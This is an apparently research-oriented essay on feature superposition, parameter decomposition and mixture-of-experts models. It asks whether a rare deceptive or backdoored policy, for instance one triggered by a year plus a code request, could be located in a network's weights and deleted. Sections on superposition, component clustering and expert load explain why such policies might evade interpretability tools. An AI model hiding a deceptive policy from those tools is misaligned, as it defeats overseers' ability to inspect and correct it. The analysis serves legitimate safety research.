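A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French. In the simplest account, each feature has its own direction in the space of a layer's outputs, and the output moves further in that direction the more strongly the feature is present. A layer that outputs m numbers can have at most m directions at right angles to one another, so the direction of any further feature must overlap with others.

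### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very small network in which this happens. Its input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

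W is a table of weights whose column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each feature's direction. The bias b adds a constant to each result, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the total over all inputs of

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ stands for how much the task depends on feature i.

In a network with two dimensions and five features of different importance, what the network stored depended on how often the features were active. When they were always active, it gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A feature can have a dimension to itself, share dimensions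 with others, or be absent. In experiments with two features and one dimension, Elhage and colleagues found that the switch between these outcomes was abrupt, like a phase change in physics.

Features can share dimensions only because ReLU can filter out small errors. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features in one dimension. When the features are rare enough, a readout with ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, but any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

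### How much of a dimension a feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure the fraction of a dimension that feature i occupies as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i. If Wᵢ is at right angles to every other direction, the other terms are zero and Cᵢ is 1. Overlaps make the denominator larger and the capacity smaller. A dropped feature has capacity 0, and the capacities of all features add up to at most m.

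In a regular pentagon of vectors of length 1, each feature has two neighbors at 72° and two more distant features at 144°. The dot products are the cosines of these angles, 0.309 and −0.809. Squaring them gives

Cᵢ = 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 1/2.5 = 0.4

The five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Two features that point in opposite directions have a capacity of 0.5 each.

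Scherlis and colleagues also worked out how training should divide capacity among features. At the optimum, a little extra capacity would lower the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares a dimension with others. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount would lower the loss by less than this, and it gets a full dimension if even the last small amount would lower the loss by more.

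The best way to divide dimensions among features can be calculated exactly for a simplified network that squares its inputs. Suppose each feature is nonzero 1% of the time and takes positive and negative values of equal size. A feature with half the importance needed for a full dimension then gets 0.49 of a dimension, and a feature with less than about 2% of that importance gets nothing. If the features are nonzero at least a third of the time, no features share a dimension.

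### Why rare features are cheap to keep

The toy model also explains how storage depends on frequency. Two equally important features can share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. With zero biases, the network's outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, the network reconstructs it exactly. If both are active, with x₁ at 0.8 and x₂ at 0.5, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, and each is wrong by 0.5, the smaller of the two values.

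The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so the two errors together cost 1/3 on average. They occur only when both features are active, which has probability p₁p₂ if the features are independent. If the network drops feature 2 instead, it loses the average of x₂², which is also 1/3, whenever that feature is active. For a rare feature 2, the costs are therefore

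dropping it: about p₂/3

letting it share: p₁p₂/3

If each feature is active once in 1,000 inputs, dropping one adds 1,000 times as much loss as letting it share a direction with another. If feature 2 becomes a thousand times rarer, both losses fall by the same factor. Sharing is still better, but only by about 0.0000003. Rare features are therefore low in priority, but keeping them in directions that other features use adds little loss.

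*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) makes the same argument for networks with many features. If the features are independent and each is active with a small probability p, the benefit of storing one more is proportional to p and the harm is proportional to p². A network that gives every stored feature its own dimension can therefore always improve by letting at least one more feature share those dimensions.

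Opposite directions are an especially favorable case, because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. In the pentagon, a fully active feature adds 0.31 to each neighbor's readout, causing a false alarm however rare the neighbor is. If a common feature is active 1% of the time, the false alarms it causes in a one-in-a-million neighbor add about 1,000 times as much error as storing that neighbor removes. A bias of −0.31 prevents them and keeps about three quarters of the error reduction from storing the neighbor. A rare feature therefore needs a strict threshold as well as a direction. Guo and colleagues similarly find that more frequent features occupy more dimensions, have less interference and need less filtering.

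Filtering becomes harder when many features are active at once. Guo and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 equally frequent features, with an average of 50 active at a time. Narrow networks stored only some of the features, while wide ones stored them all. The width needed to store all n features grows roughly as E log(n/E), where E is the average number active at once. In this example, that is about 265, up to a constant factor. When the features had different frequencies, the networks tended to store the more common ones first.

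### Superposition in real language models

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) looked for the same geometry in four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. They treated each token as a feature and examined the last weight matrix, which turns the residual stream into logits and has one row for each token. These models fit more than 50,000 tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, as it would for vectors packed as close to right angles as possible. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, the typical overlap would be about 1/64, an angle of roughly 89°.

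Some of these tokens are very rare. If token frequency were exactly proportional to 1/rank, the rarest of 50,000 tokens would occur about once in 570,000. But the network's design reserves a row for every token and none for rare behaviors, so this evidence cannot show that a network would store one.

Features may also overlap because they are related. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models align related features to share information between them, and offers evidence from a small set of features that people had rated. If so, the neighbors of a rare feature are probably related to it.

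Nobody has a reliable list of a real model's features. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the autoencoder's directions.

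### A behavior needed once in a million tokens

Suppose a behavior is useful on one token in a million, and learning it would raise the probability of the right token there from 1/1,000 to 1/2. The loss on that token would fall by ln 500, or 6.2, so the average loss would fall by 0.0000062. A training run of a trillion tokens would include a million examples, which is enough data to learn the behavior. But the network would learn it only if no other use of the same capacity would lower the loss more.

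The gain also has to exceed any penalty that does not depend on frequency, such as weight decay. In Liu and colleagues' toy networks, strong weight decay reduced the number of stored features to roughly the number of dimensions.

A deceptive policy that never misbehaves in training is a more extreme case, because its misbehavior does not lower the training loss at all. The frequency argument therefore gives no reason for a network to store it. The policy would have to arise as a side effect of something useful, or consist largely of parts the network keeps for other purposes.

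A network can produce a useful rare behavior by storing a lookup, which links a particular pattern to a particular response, or by reusing common features. It needs a lookup when nothing else it has learned predicts the answer. For example, a random 20-digit serial number contains about 66 bits of information that no general skill can supply. But a network that can already write recipes and sonnets has to store very little more to write a recipe as a sonnet, even if that request is extremely rare. A lookup becomes less practical as the situations in which the behavior has to work become more varied.

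Merullo and colleagues give evidence about lookups, since the loss has low average curvature along weight directions that few inputs use. A direction that matters on one token in a million would need a million times as much curvature on that token to match the average of a direction that matters on every token.

Average curvature does not simply track the number of past examples, though. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image generators and measures how the loss bends as the input changes, not as the weights change. This input curvature did not reflect how many copies of an individual image were in the training set.

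Merullo and colleagues also trained an image classifier after giving random labels to 10% of its training images. The classifier could learn these labels only by memorizing them. Removing low-curvature directions from its first and last layers reduced the share of memorized labels it reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%. It then gave the correct label for 66.5% of the randomly labeled images, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The classifier had apparently stored the memorized labels as exceptions, in addition to a general ability to classify images that still worked without them.

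Memorized and ordinary text were less cleanly separated in the language model. In one layer, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded only 23% more strongly to memorized text than to ordinary text, so the model used them for both. After the edit, the model's perplexity on general text rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the typical probability it gave to the correct token fell by about 17%.

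### Computing with shared neurons

Storing a feature is easier than computing it from other features. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) shows that, for a broad class of logical tasks, a network of n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, even though a layer of n neurons can represent a number of features that grows exponentially with n. For 10,000 neurons, the limit on computed features is roughly ten million, up to a constant factor. Computing m features also requires a number of weights that grows at least as fast as m log m. A rare behavior that required many new intermediate features would therefore need many more neurons and weights than one that reused existing features.

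A layer can compute many simple combinations of existing features with few neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a layer that detects, for every pair among m features, whether both are present. Each answer is approximately right, and the number of neurons needed grows only as m^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. If we ignore those factors and the constants, 100 neurons could handle all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features. This is consistent with Adler and Shavit's limit, which comes from the information needed to specify one task out of many, because detecting every pair is a single fixed task.

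The design proves that such a layer can exist, but it doesn't prove that gradient descent would find it. If trained networks do something similar, a trigger that combines two common features, such as a certain year and a request for code, might not need its own neurons. Each of the 100 neurons would help detect thousands of other pairs, so deleting one would slightly disturb many detections instead of removing a single trigger.

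### A small share of capacity is not a small weight

A feature in the pentagon has a capacity of 0.4, which measures how well its direction is protected from interference. This doesn't give it 40% of the influence over the output. When it is the only active feature, the network can rebuild most of its value, and the other four features do not dilute it. A rare feature with a tiny share of capacity can therefore have a strong effect whenever it is active. This is closer to gating than to a Bayesian mixture, in which a posterior weight multiplies everything a hypothesis predicts, on every input.

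A stored feature is not a component hypothesis, since a complete policy would need many features and the computations that connect them to actions.

Sharing also makes it hard to remove one feature without damaging others. If an engineer erases one pentagon feature by deleting everything along its direction, the two neighbors at 72° keep 90% of their squared length, but the two features at 144° keep only 35%. All four now lie on a single line, two on each side of the origin, so the network can no longer distinguish the two on the same side.

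An engineer who knew W could avoid this by setting the feature's column to zero, leaving the other four unchanged. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, hope to find an equivalent in real networks. They suggest that a fact such as the sky being blue might correspond to one direction in the space of all the weights, even if it is spread over many neurons and layers. Removing that direction should then make no difference on inputs that don't use the fact. Their method recovered the toy model's separate features, which were known in advance.

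Erasing a direction should also do less damage in a wide network than in the pentagon. If unrelated features in a layer with 4,096 dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/4,096, erasing one direction removes only about 0.02% of another feature's squared length on average. Erasing 400 such directions would remove roughly 10%. Related features may overlap much more, so they would lose the most.

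### Important features have nearly private directions

The models that predict sharing also predict that the most important features will share least. In the toy model, these features were the last to lose their own dimensions as sparsity increased. In the strongly superposed toy networks of Liu and colleagues, the most frequent features stayed close to right angles with one another, while the rarer ones overlapped more. At most about m²/2 features can do this in a network with m dimensions, but that is still more than eight million when m is 4,096. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) found even less overlap in toy networks that divide their work among several experts.

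This weakens the argument that everything in a large network is entangled through its geometry. But many behaviors can still depend on a feature that has a direction almost to itself. A deceptive policy would need to represent what a user wants and what an action would lead to, and ordinary tasks constantly require the same information. Such features are the most likely to have nearly private directions, and erasing one would damage every behavior that uses it. The policy's own trigger would be active far less often, so it would be more likely to share its direction with other features.

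## Splitting a language model's weights into components

Single neurons are a poor unit for decomposing a network because superposition lets unrelated features share a neuron. The network could still be modular, meaning that it has distinct parts that do different jobs on different inputs, but those parts would not be single neurons. Some researchers now look for them in combinations of weights.

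### Testing for modules

One way to test for modularity is to treat the network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as links, and look for clusters of neurons with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest. Such a cluster may still do several jobs, or only part of one. A more direct test is to learn one mask for each subtask, using the kind of mask that Bhaskar and colleagues applied to BERT. If the masks for two subtasks barely overlap, the network probably handles those subtasks separately.

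In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried to separate two tasks by pruning. They trained small networks on strings of bits. One task was to say whether an odd number of nine particular bits were on, and the other was to do the same for nine other bits. The trained network's connections were dense and had no obvious structure, even though the tasks used separate bits and each could have had its own neurons.

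The researchers ablated each neuron, measured how much the error on A changed, and deleted the neurons that mattered least. They deleted as many as they could while still being able to recover A with a little extra training. Often the pruned network could also recover some of its ability on B. How much it could recover depended heavily on the random seed, and in some networks pruning for A reliably removed B. Extra training on A, with a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights toward zero together, made B much easier to remove. But this training changed the network, so the result doesn't show that B was separable before.

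Michaud and colleagues also found that some skills are hard to learn without simpler ones. None of 40 networks learned a 16-bit version of the task from two billion examples of it alone. When the training data also included its four-bit parts, 27 of 40 learned it. They stress that the task is contrived, but a complicated policy might also have to build on skills that the network learns for other reasons.

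### Dividing the weights instead of the neurons

A network's weights form one long list of numbers. Parameter decomposition writes this list as a sum of other lists of the same length, called parameter components. A component can change many neurons in several layers by small amounts, so it does not have to follow the boundaries of the architecture. There are infinitely many ways to split a list, and the method needs some aims to choose among them:

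- The components should add up to the original weights.
- The network should need only a few of them to produce its output on any one input.
- Each component should be as simple as possible. Otherwise the whole network would count as a single component.

Braun and colleagues introduced the attribution-based version in January 2025. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the k highest-scoring components and adjusts them to bring the result closer to the original output. A penalty favors components that use few directions in few layers. The method separated features in superposition. It also recovered the known parts of toy networks that compute more functions than they have neurons, including networks whose parts span several layers.

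The method is impractical for larger networks, as Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey explained in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). Every component takes as much memory as the whole network, someone has to choose k in advance, and gradients are often poor estimates of what would happen if a component were missing. Their own method, published that June, splits each weight matrix W into simpler pieces called subcomponents:

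W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Given an input a, subcomponent i adds (vᵢ·a)uᵢ to the matrix's output, where uᵢ and vᵢ are vectors. Its contribution depends only on the input's component along vᵢ and always lies along uᵢ. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows the method to separate features in superposition.

Small helper networks predict a subcomponent's causal importance g for each input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). The training program multiplies the subcomponent by

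m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential subcomponent always keeps its full strength, while a removable one can have any strength from zero to full. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the helper networks so that the output stays close to the original under these random changes, and a penalty pushes the importances toward zero.

Partial removal catches errors that complete removal would miss. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Deleting both leaves the logit unchanged, so both might look unimportant. If they are instead scaled by random strengths of 0.9 and 0.2, they add 4.5 and subtract 1, and the logit rises by 3.5. The method therefore has to treat both as important.

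Random strengths are rarely the worst combination, though. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added an adversary, a second optimizer that searches for the strengths that damage the output most. When they left it out of training, an adversary could make the reconstruction worse than random by changing only the subcomponents the method had marked as unimportant.

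This stricter test rules out some uninformative decompositions. For example, a method could invent a separate component for every training example and switch on only that component when the example appears. It would reproduce every output without revealing how the network works. The test rules this out because the components would interfere with one another when the adversary turned on several of them. Robust components can also be combined, so if one set explains the output on one input and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should still work on both.

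### Ten thousand pieces of a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial method to a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, which they had trained on a large collection of text. They split its 24 internal weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, and on average 205 were important for any one token.

Few subcomponents are marked as important per token, partly because training penalizes the method for marking more. The number in use hardly changed when the researchers allowed half, twice or four times as many subcomponents. This result is more informative because it suggests that the method is finding structure in the network rather than cutting it into as many pieces as it is allowed.

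They also measured how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column of the table gives the share of its total training computation that the original model had used when its loss matched the decomposed model's.

| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
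| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the subcomponents of nonzero importance, the model's typical probability for the correct token is about 21% lower than the original's. So the model keeps much of its ability, but it loses most of what it learned in the last part of training, which was presumably subtler.

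The adversary could do far more damage. After 20 steps of searching, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83, where zero would mean identical predictions. After 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues want to improve this, but they do not think complete robustness is desirable. In a network with superposition, many inactive circuits each add a little noise that normally cancels out, and an adversary can break this cancellation by removing only circuits whose noise has the same sign.

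This kind of analysis could also miss a rare policy. The researchers counted a subcomponent as in use if its average importance was above one in a million, so a subcomponent that was essential on fewer than one token in a million would fall below the cutoff. If the text never triggered a behavior, nothing in the method would favor isolating it.

### Attention behaviors that several heads share

The subcomponents of this model's attention layers typically spanned several heads, although researchers usually study attention one head at a time. For example, one head in the second layer mostly attends to the previous token, and others do so to a lesser degree. A single pair of subcomponents accounted for much of this. One is part of the queries, which determine what a token attends to, and the other is part of the keys, which determine what attends to it. When the researchers removed the query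 subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them.

The same query subcomponent also works with a different key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the ends of earlier phrases and sentences, at distances that vary by head. The query subcomponent is important on about 97% of tokens, so removing it would damage much more than one behavior.

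Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only when a word like "it" or "there" comes before them. In those cases it matches one of two key subcomponents and helps the model recognize phrases such as "there is". Its effect depends on whether a matching key subcomponent is active, so it has no fixed share of influence over the output.

### Small circuits can be misleading

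Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model predicts "her" in "The princess lost her crown". The whole model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When they kept only the subcomponents the prediction needed, without using an adversary, six were left. Four carry the information that a princess is female from one token to the next, and two respond to the verb "lost". These six alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, so they seemed to do better than the whole model.

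The probability fell below 0.0005 when an adversary could vary the strengths of the other subcomponents. The six subcomponents could produce the word, but they could not suppress other computations that favored different words. A search that included an adversary kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was 0.443. The researchers think the same problem affects much of the earlier work that used masks to find subnetworks. This is another reason to doubt that a subnetwork that performs well after pruning is a policy the network already contained.

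They repeated the search with "The prince lost his crown" and found 160 subcomponents, 95 of which were also among the 150 found at the same positions in the princess sentence. A six-part circuit for "his" also predicted "his" when they gave it the princess sentence. The male pronoun may therefore be a default that the model overrides when it detects a female subject. The two predictions share most of their subcomponents and differ by a single word, so they only slightly resemble rival answers.

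### Editing one subcomponent by hand

If a behavior depends on one subcomponent, an engineer should be able to change the behavior by editing that subcomponent. The researchers tested this with emoticons such as ":)". They chose a subcomponent that responds to the first character of an emoticon and replaced the direction it writes to with one that raises the logit for the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

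The edit also changed predictions elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues compared these side effects with those of a small trained adjustment to the same matrix. An adjustment trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects than the edit on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon, but larger ones on other text. An adjustment trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects in both places. They call their example cherry-picked, because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. The experiment shows that a narrow behavior can sometimes be changed through one subcomponent out of 10,000, but not that most behaviors can.

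### Transformers trained to have small circuits

Another approach is to train a network so that it is easier to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with models that predict Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

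The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask that kept as few parts as possible while still letting the model do the task well. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. When they removed a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, the model did far worse on that task.

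The circuit for closing strings has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the output. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, but closing strings uses only nine, so even in this very sparse model, a part of one circuit may also belong to others.

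Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the tokens so far. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability, which is some evidence that those models use a similar method.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a large fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, unlike the weights in ordinary models. But training forced these circuits to be small. At a fixed size, sparser models were worse at predicting code, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Ordinary training doesn't force circuits to be small, so the results are weak evidence about how separable the behaviors of ordinary models are.

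### Components and the four tests

A subcomponent is more like a step in a program than a complete hypothesis. The network uses it on some inputs and combines it with other steps. It may help one token attend to another, or add a vector to the residual stream, but it doesn't give a competent prediction on its own.

Whether a subcomponent can be removed alone depends on how widely the network uses it. The emoticon subcomponent is close to separable, while the query subcomponent that attends to recent tokens is thoroughly entangled. The decomposition is designed to find subcomponents that the network can do without on most inputs, but permanently deleting one also removes it on the inputs where it matters.

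A single number, vᵢ·a, does multiply everything a subcomponent writes. But this number can be negative, changes from token to token, and multiplies a contribution to a shared sum instead of a prediction. One ablation result shows how such contributions can combine. The model gave the closing bracket in "< u , v >" a probability of 0.547. Removing one subcomponent lowered this to 0.158, removing another lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. Adding the two changes in log-odds predicts about 0.048 for removing both, while subtracting the two drops in probability from 0.547 gives a negative number. In this case, at least, the subcomponents acted much more like terms in a logit than like weighted predictions in a Bayesian mixture.

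None of these experiments tests whether vᵢ·a changes with evidence as Bayes' rule requires. A helper network outside the model computes the causal importance g, which estimates how much the output depends on a subcomponent. Because g lies between 0 and 1, it resembles a posterior weight more than vᵢ·a does, but it doesn't estimate how probable a hypothesis is.

### Whether a group of components could form a policy

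The network could still contain complete policies. A deceptive policy could consist of several components that are each incomplete, just as a chess program consists of lines that can't play chess on their own.

Bushnaq and colleagues do have a method for grouping subcomponents. It gives each possible grouping a cost,

cost = Σ sᵢ(log₂ k + αrᵢ)

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often group i is active, and rᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. A group counts as active whenever any of its members is. The constant α sets how heavily the method penalizes large groups. Merging two subcomponents lowers the cost if they are usually active together, because the method then has one group to list instead of two.

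The groups they describe are narrow, and neither of these two resembles a policy: one has members in two attention layers and responds to left angle brackets, and the other has four members that respond to various opening brackets, quotation marks and the starts of links. But this is weak evidence against larger groups, because the researchers rarely used the clustering and did not tune α carefully. The method also considers only subcomponents that are active on the same token, so it would miss a group whose members are active on different tokens in a sentence. And a model with 67 million weights is probably too small to have a deceptive policy.

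Even a well-tuned version of this method might fail to group a deceptive policy's parts together. Suppose a trigger is active on one token in a million and always uses a planning component that ordinary tasks use on one token in ten. Over a million tokens, merging the two would save log₂ k + α, or about 13 + α if the number of groups, k, is 10,000, but it would add α on each of the 100,000 tokens that use the planning component. The method would therefore keep them separate unless α were tiny, even though the policy needs both.

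## Mixture-of-experts models: could one expert hold a rare misaligned policy

A mixture-of-experts model is built with some of its parts already separated, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had to search for the components of their language model. Its designers replace the large block of neurons in a layer with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The model can then store far more weights than it uses on any one token, which has made the design common among leading language models. If a rare misaligned policy were confined to one expert that did nothing else, engineers could perhaps delete that expert and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

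### How the router weights the experts

When a token's vector x reaches the layer, the router computes a score for each expert, using a learned vector for that expert. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is expert i's output vector and gᵢ(x) is its weight. The layer turns the chosen experts' scores into weights the same way a network turns logits into probabilities. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the first two get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. Another version converts all four scores and keeps only the top two results, which gives the same two experts weights of about 0.64 and 0.24.

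Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, give the sizes of four open models:

| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Always active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 64 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 | 4 | 0 |

Wurgaft and colleagues had to infer the weights in their formula from a network's behavior, whereas a router's weights are explicit numbers inside the model. But the router computes new ones for every token in every layer. OLMoE uses 16 sets of eight weights to process a single token, and an expert with a weight of 0.7 on one token may have no weight on the next. Each weight multiplies its expert's output, a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream for later layers to process. No expert predicts the next token on its own, so an expert is not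 a component hypothesis. This doesn't settle whether router scores follow evidence as Bayes' rule requires.

Without a correction, training tends to settle on a few experts and leave the others undertrained. Engineers therefore often add a load-balancing penalty to the training loss. Chaudhari and colleagues use a standard version,

αN Σ fₑPₑ

where N is the number of experts, fₑ is the fraction of inputs that go to expert e, Pₑ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α sets the strength of the penalty. It pushes the router to give every expert an equal share, which in OLMoE would be 8/64, or 12.5% of tokens. The penalty depends only on these totals, so it does not favor sending any particular kind of token to any particular expert.

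### What experts specialize in

Recent studies have mostly found that experts do not specialize in subjects such as medicine or law, but the studies disagree about what experts do instead.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, examined OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They sorted the 57 subjects of a multiple-choice exam into nine domains, such as mathematics, biomedicine, and business and law. They averaged each expert's routing weight within each domain and compared the top experts across domains. The average overlap between domains was about 0.87 in all three models, where 1 would mean identical sets. With sets of eight experts, two domains typically shared seven or eight. In the layers they describe in detail, a "standing committee" of two to five experts received between 30% and 70% of the routing weight across domains.

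Wang and colleagues also switched off the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of questions the model answered correctly fell from 39% to 12% without the committee in layer 2, 9% without the one in layer 10, and 3% without the one in layer 26. The committees clearly matter for these questions, but Wang and colleagues did not systematically compare this with switching off random or equally busy experts, so other experts may matter just as much.

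In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found that experts had much narrower roles. They first tested how well individual neurons in 12 models detected 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and kinds of code. A single neuron inside an expert was often nearly enough to detect a concept, while in ordinary models it took several neurons combined. The difference was larger in models that use a smaller fraction of their experts at a time.

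Herbst and colleagues then labeled hundreds of whole experts. For each one, they collected the 20 passages in which it contributed most to the residual stream, measured by the length of gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x), and asked a language model to describe the expert's role in a sentence. One expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to text about Iran's administrative geography. They conclude that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks instead of broad subjects. To test the labels, a second language model used them to predict which passages activated each expert. Most labels scored above 0.8 on F1, an accuracy measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses.

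Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that a single expert usually handles many unrelated tasks. They used sparse autoencoders to break the residual stream into features and found, for each expert, the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning and counted how many groups each expert's 20 features fell into. An expert that specialized in one subject would score 1, and a random selection of features would score about 16.6. The average was 10.8 in a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of GPT-OSS-20B. One expert handled both instructions to a C compiler and herbs and spices.

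Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Subjects that rarely appear together can share an expert with little interference, as rare features can share a direction. Load balancing may also split subjects up, because if a batch of training text covers only a few subjects, the router can use all its experts evenly only by dividing each subject among several of them. The second reason seems weaker for OLMoE, whose batches contain 4 million tokens and so probably cover many subjects.

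Chaudhari and colleagues' toy networks seem to support the opposite conclusion, since their experts had less superposition than an ordinary network with the same total number of weights. Features in different experts cannot interfere with each other, because the experts have separate weights. But when the researchers started each expert with five features of unequal importance, often only the most important ones ended up with private directions. In larger toy networks with standard starting weights, 461 of 1,000 experts had no feature with a private direction. So even this more favorable result gives little reason to expect a private direction for something rare and unimportant to training.

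### Whether the studies really conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things:

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Average routing weights, mostly at the last token of exam questions | The same few experts in every domain |
| Herbst and colleagues | Passages where an expert contributes most | One narrow task per expert |
| Lasy and colleagues | Features that predict when the router chooses an expert | Many unrelated features per expert |
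| Chaudhari and colleagues | Directions inside the experts of toy networks | Less superposition than in ordinary networks |

Herbst and colleagues looked at the tokens that activate each expert most strongly, which can be a much narrower set than all the tokens it processes. If the load were even, each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would process 6.25% of all tokens, but Iranian administrative geography makes up far less of ordinary text than that. Either the expert with that label has an extremely light load, or the label describes only a small part of what it processes.

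Lasy and colleagues tested this by applying a similar labeling method to a broader sample of passages, which better reflected how often the router chooses each expert. Labels based on peak contributions had an average F1 of 0.38 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.31 for OLMoE. In OLMoE, 19% of these labels were so narrow that they scored zero. The team's own labels, which combine many features, scored 0.49 and 0.60. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the earlier study, where a classifier that always answered "active" would have scored 0.67. But the drop suggests that a label can correctly describe an expert's peak contributions and still miss most of what the expert does.

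The standing committees may be partly a result of the exam format. The last token of each question is probably part of the same stock wording in every subject, so an expert that specializes in the ends of questions would look like a generalist. Wang and colleagues also found, in general web text, that words such as "which" and "the" went to the same committee experts across domains, while technical terms were spread over many experts. This is compatible with Herbst and colleagues' account, since grammar is useful in every subject.

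Lasy and colleagues' result depends on autoencoder features, which may not be the features the model uses, and the toy networks are too simple to show how experts in large models store information. Still, none of these studies found an expert that handled only one broad subject, let alone one that held a complete policy.

### How much of an expert one rare behavior could fill

Suppose a behavior is useful on one token in a million. In a balanced OLMoE layer, each expert would process 125,000 of those million tokens, so the behavior would account for at most 8 in a million of the tokens any expert processes. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, where experts have half the load, the figure is 16 in a million. An expert with a balanced load therefore cannot be dedicated to the behavior. Deleting an OLMoE expert to remove the behavior would also change the layer's output on the other 124,999 tokens.

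However, balancing is only approximate, and Herbst and colleagues note that experts can process vastly different numbers of tokens. For the behavior to make up half of the tokens an expert processes, the expert would have to receive only two tokens in a million, which is 1/62,500 of its balanced share in OLMoE.

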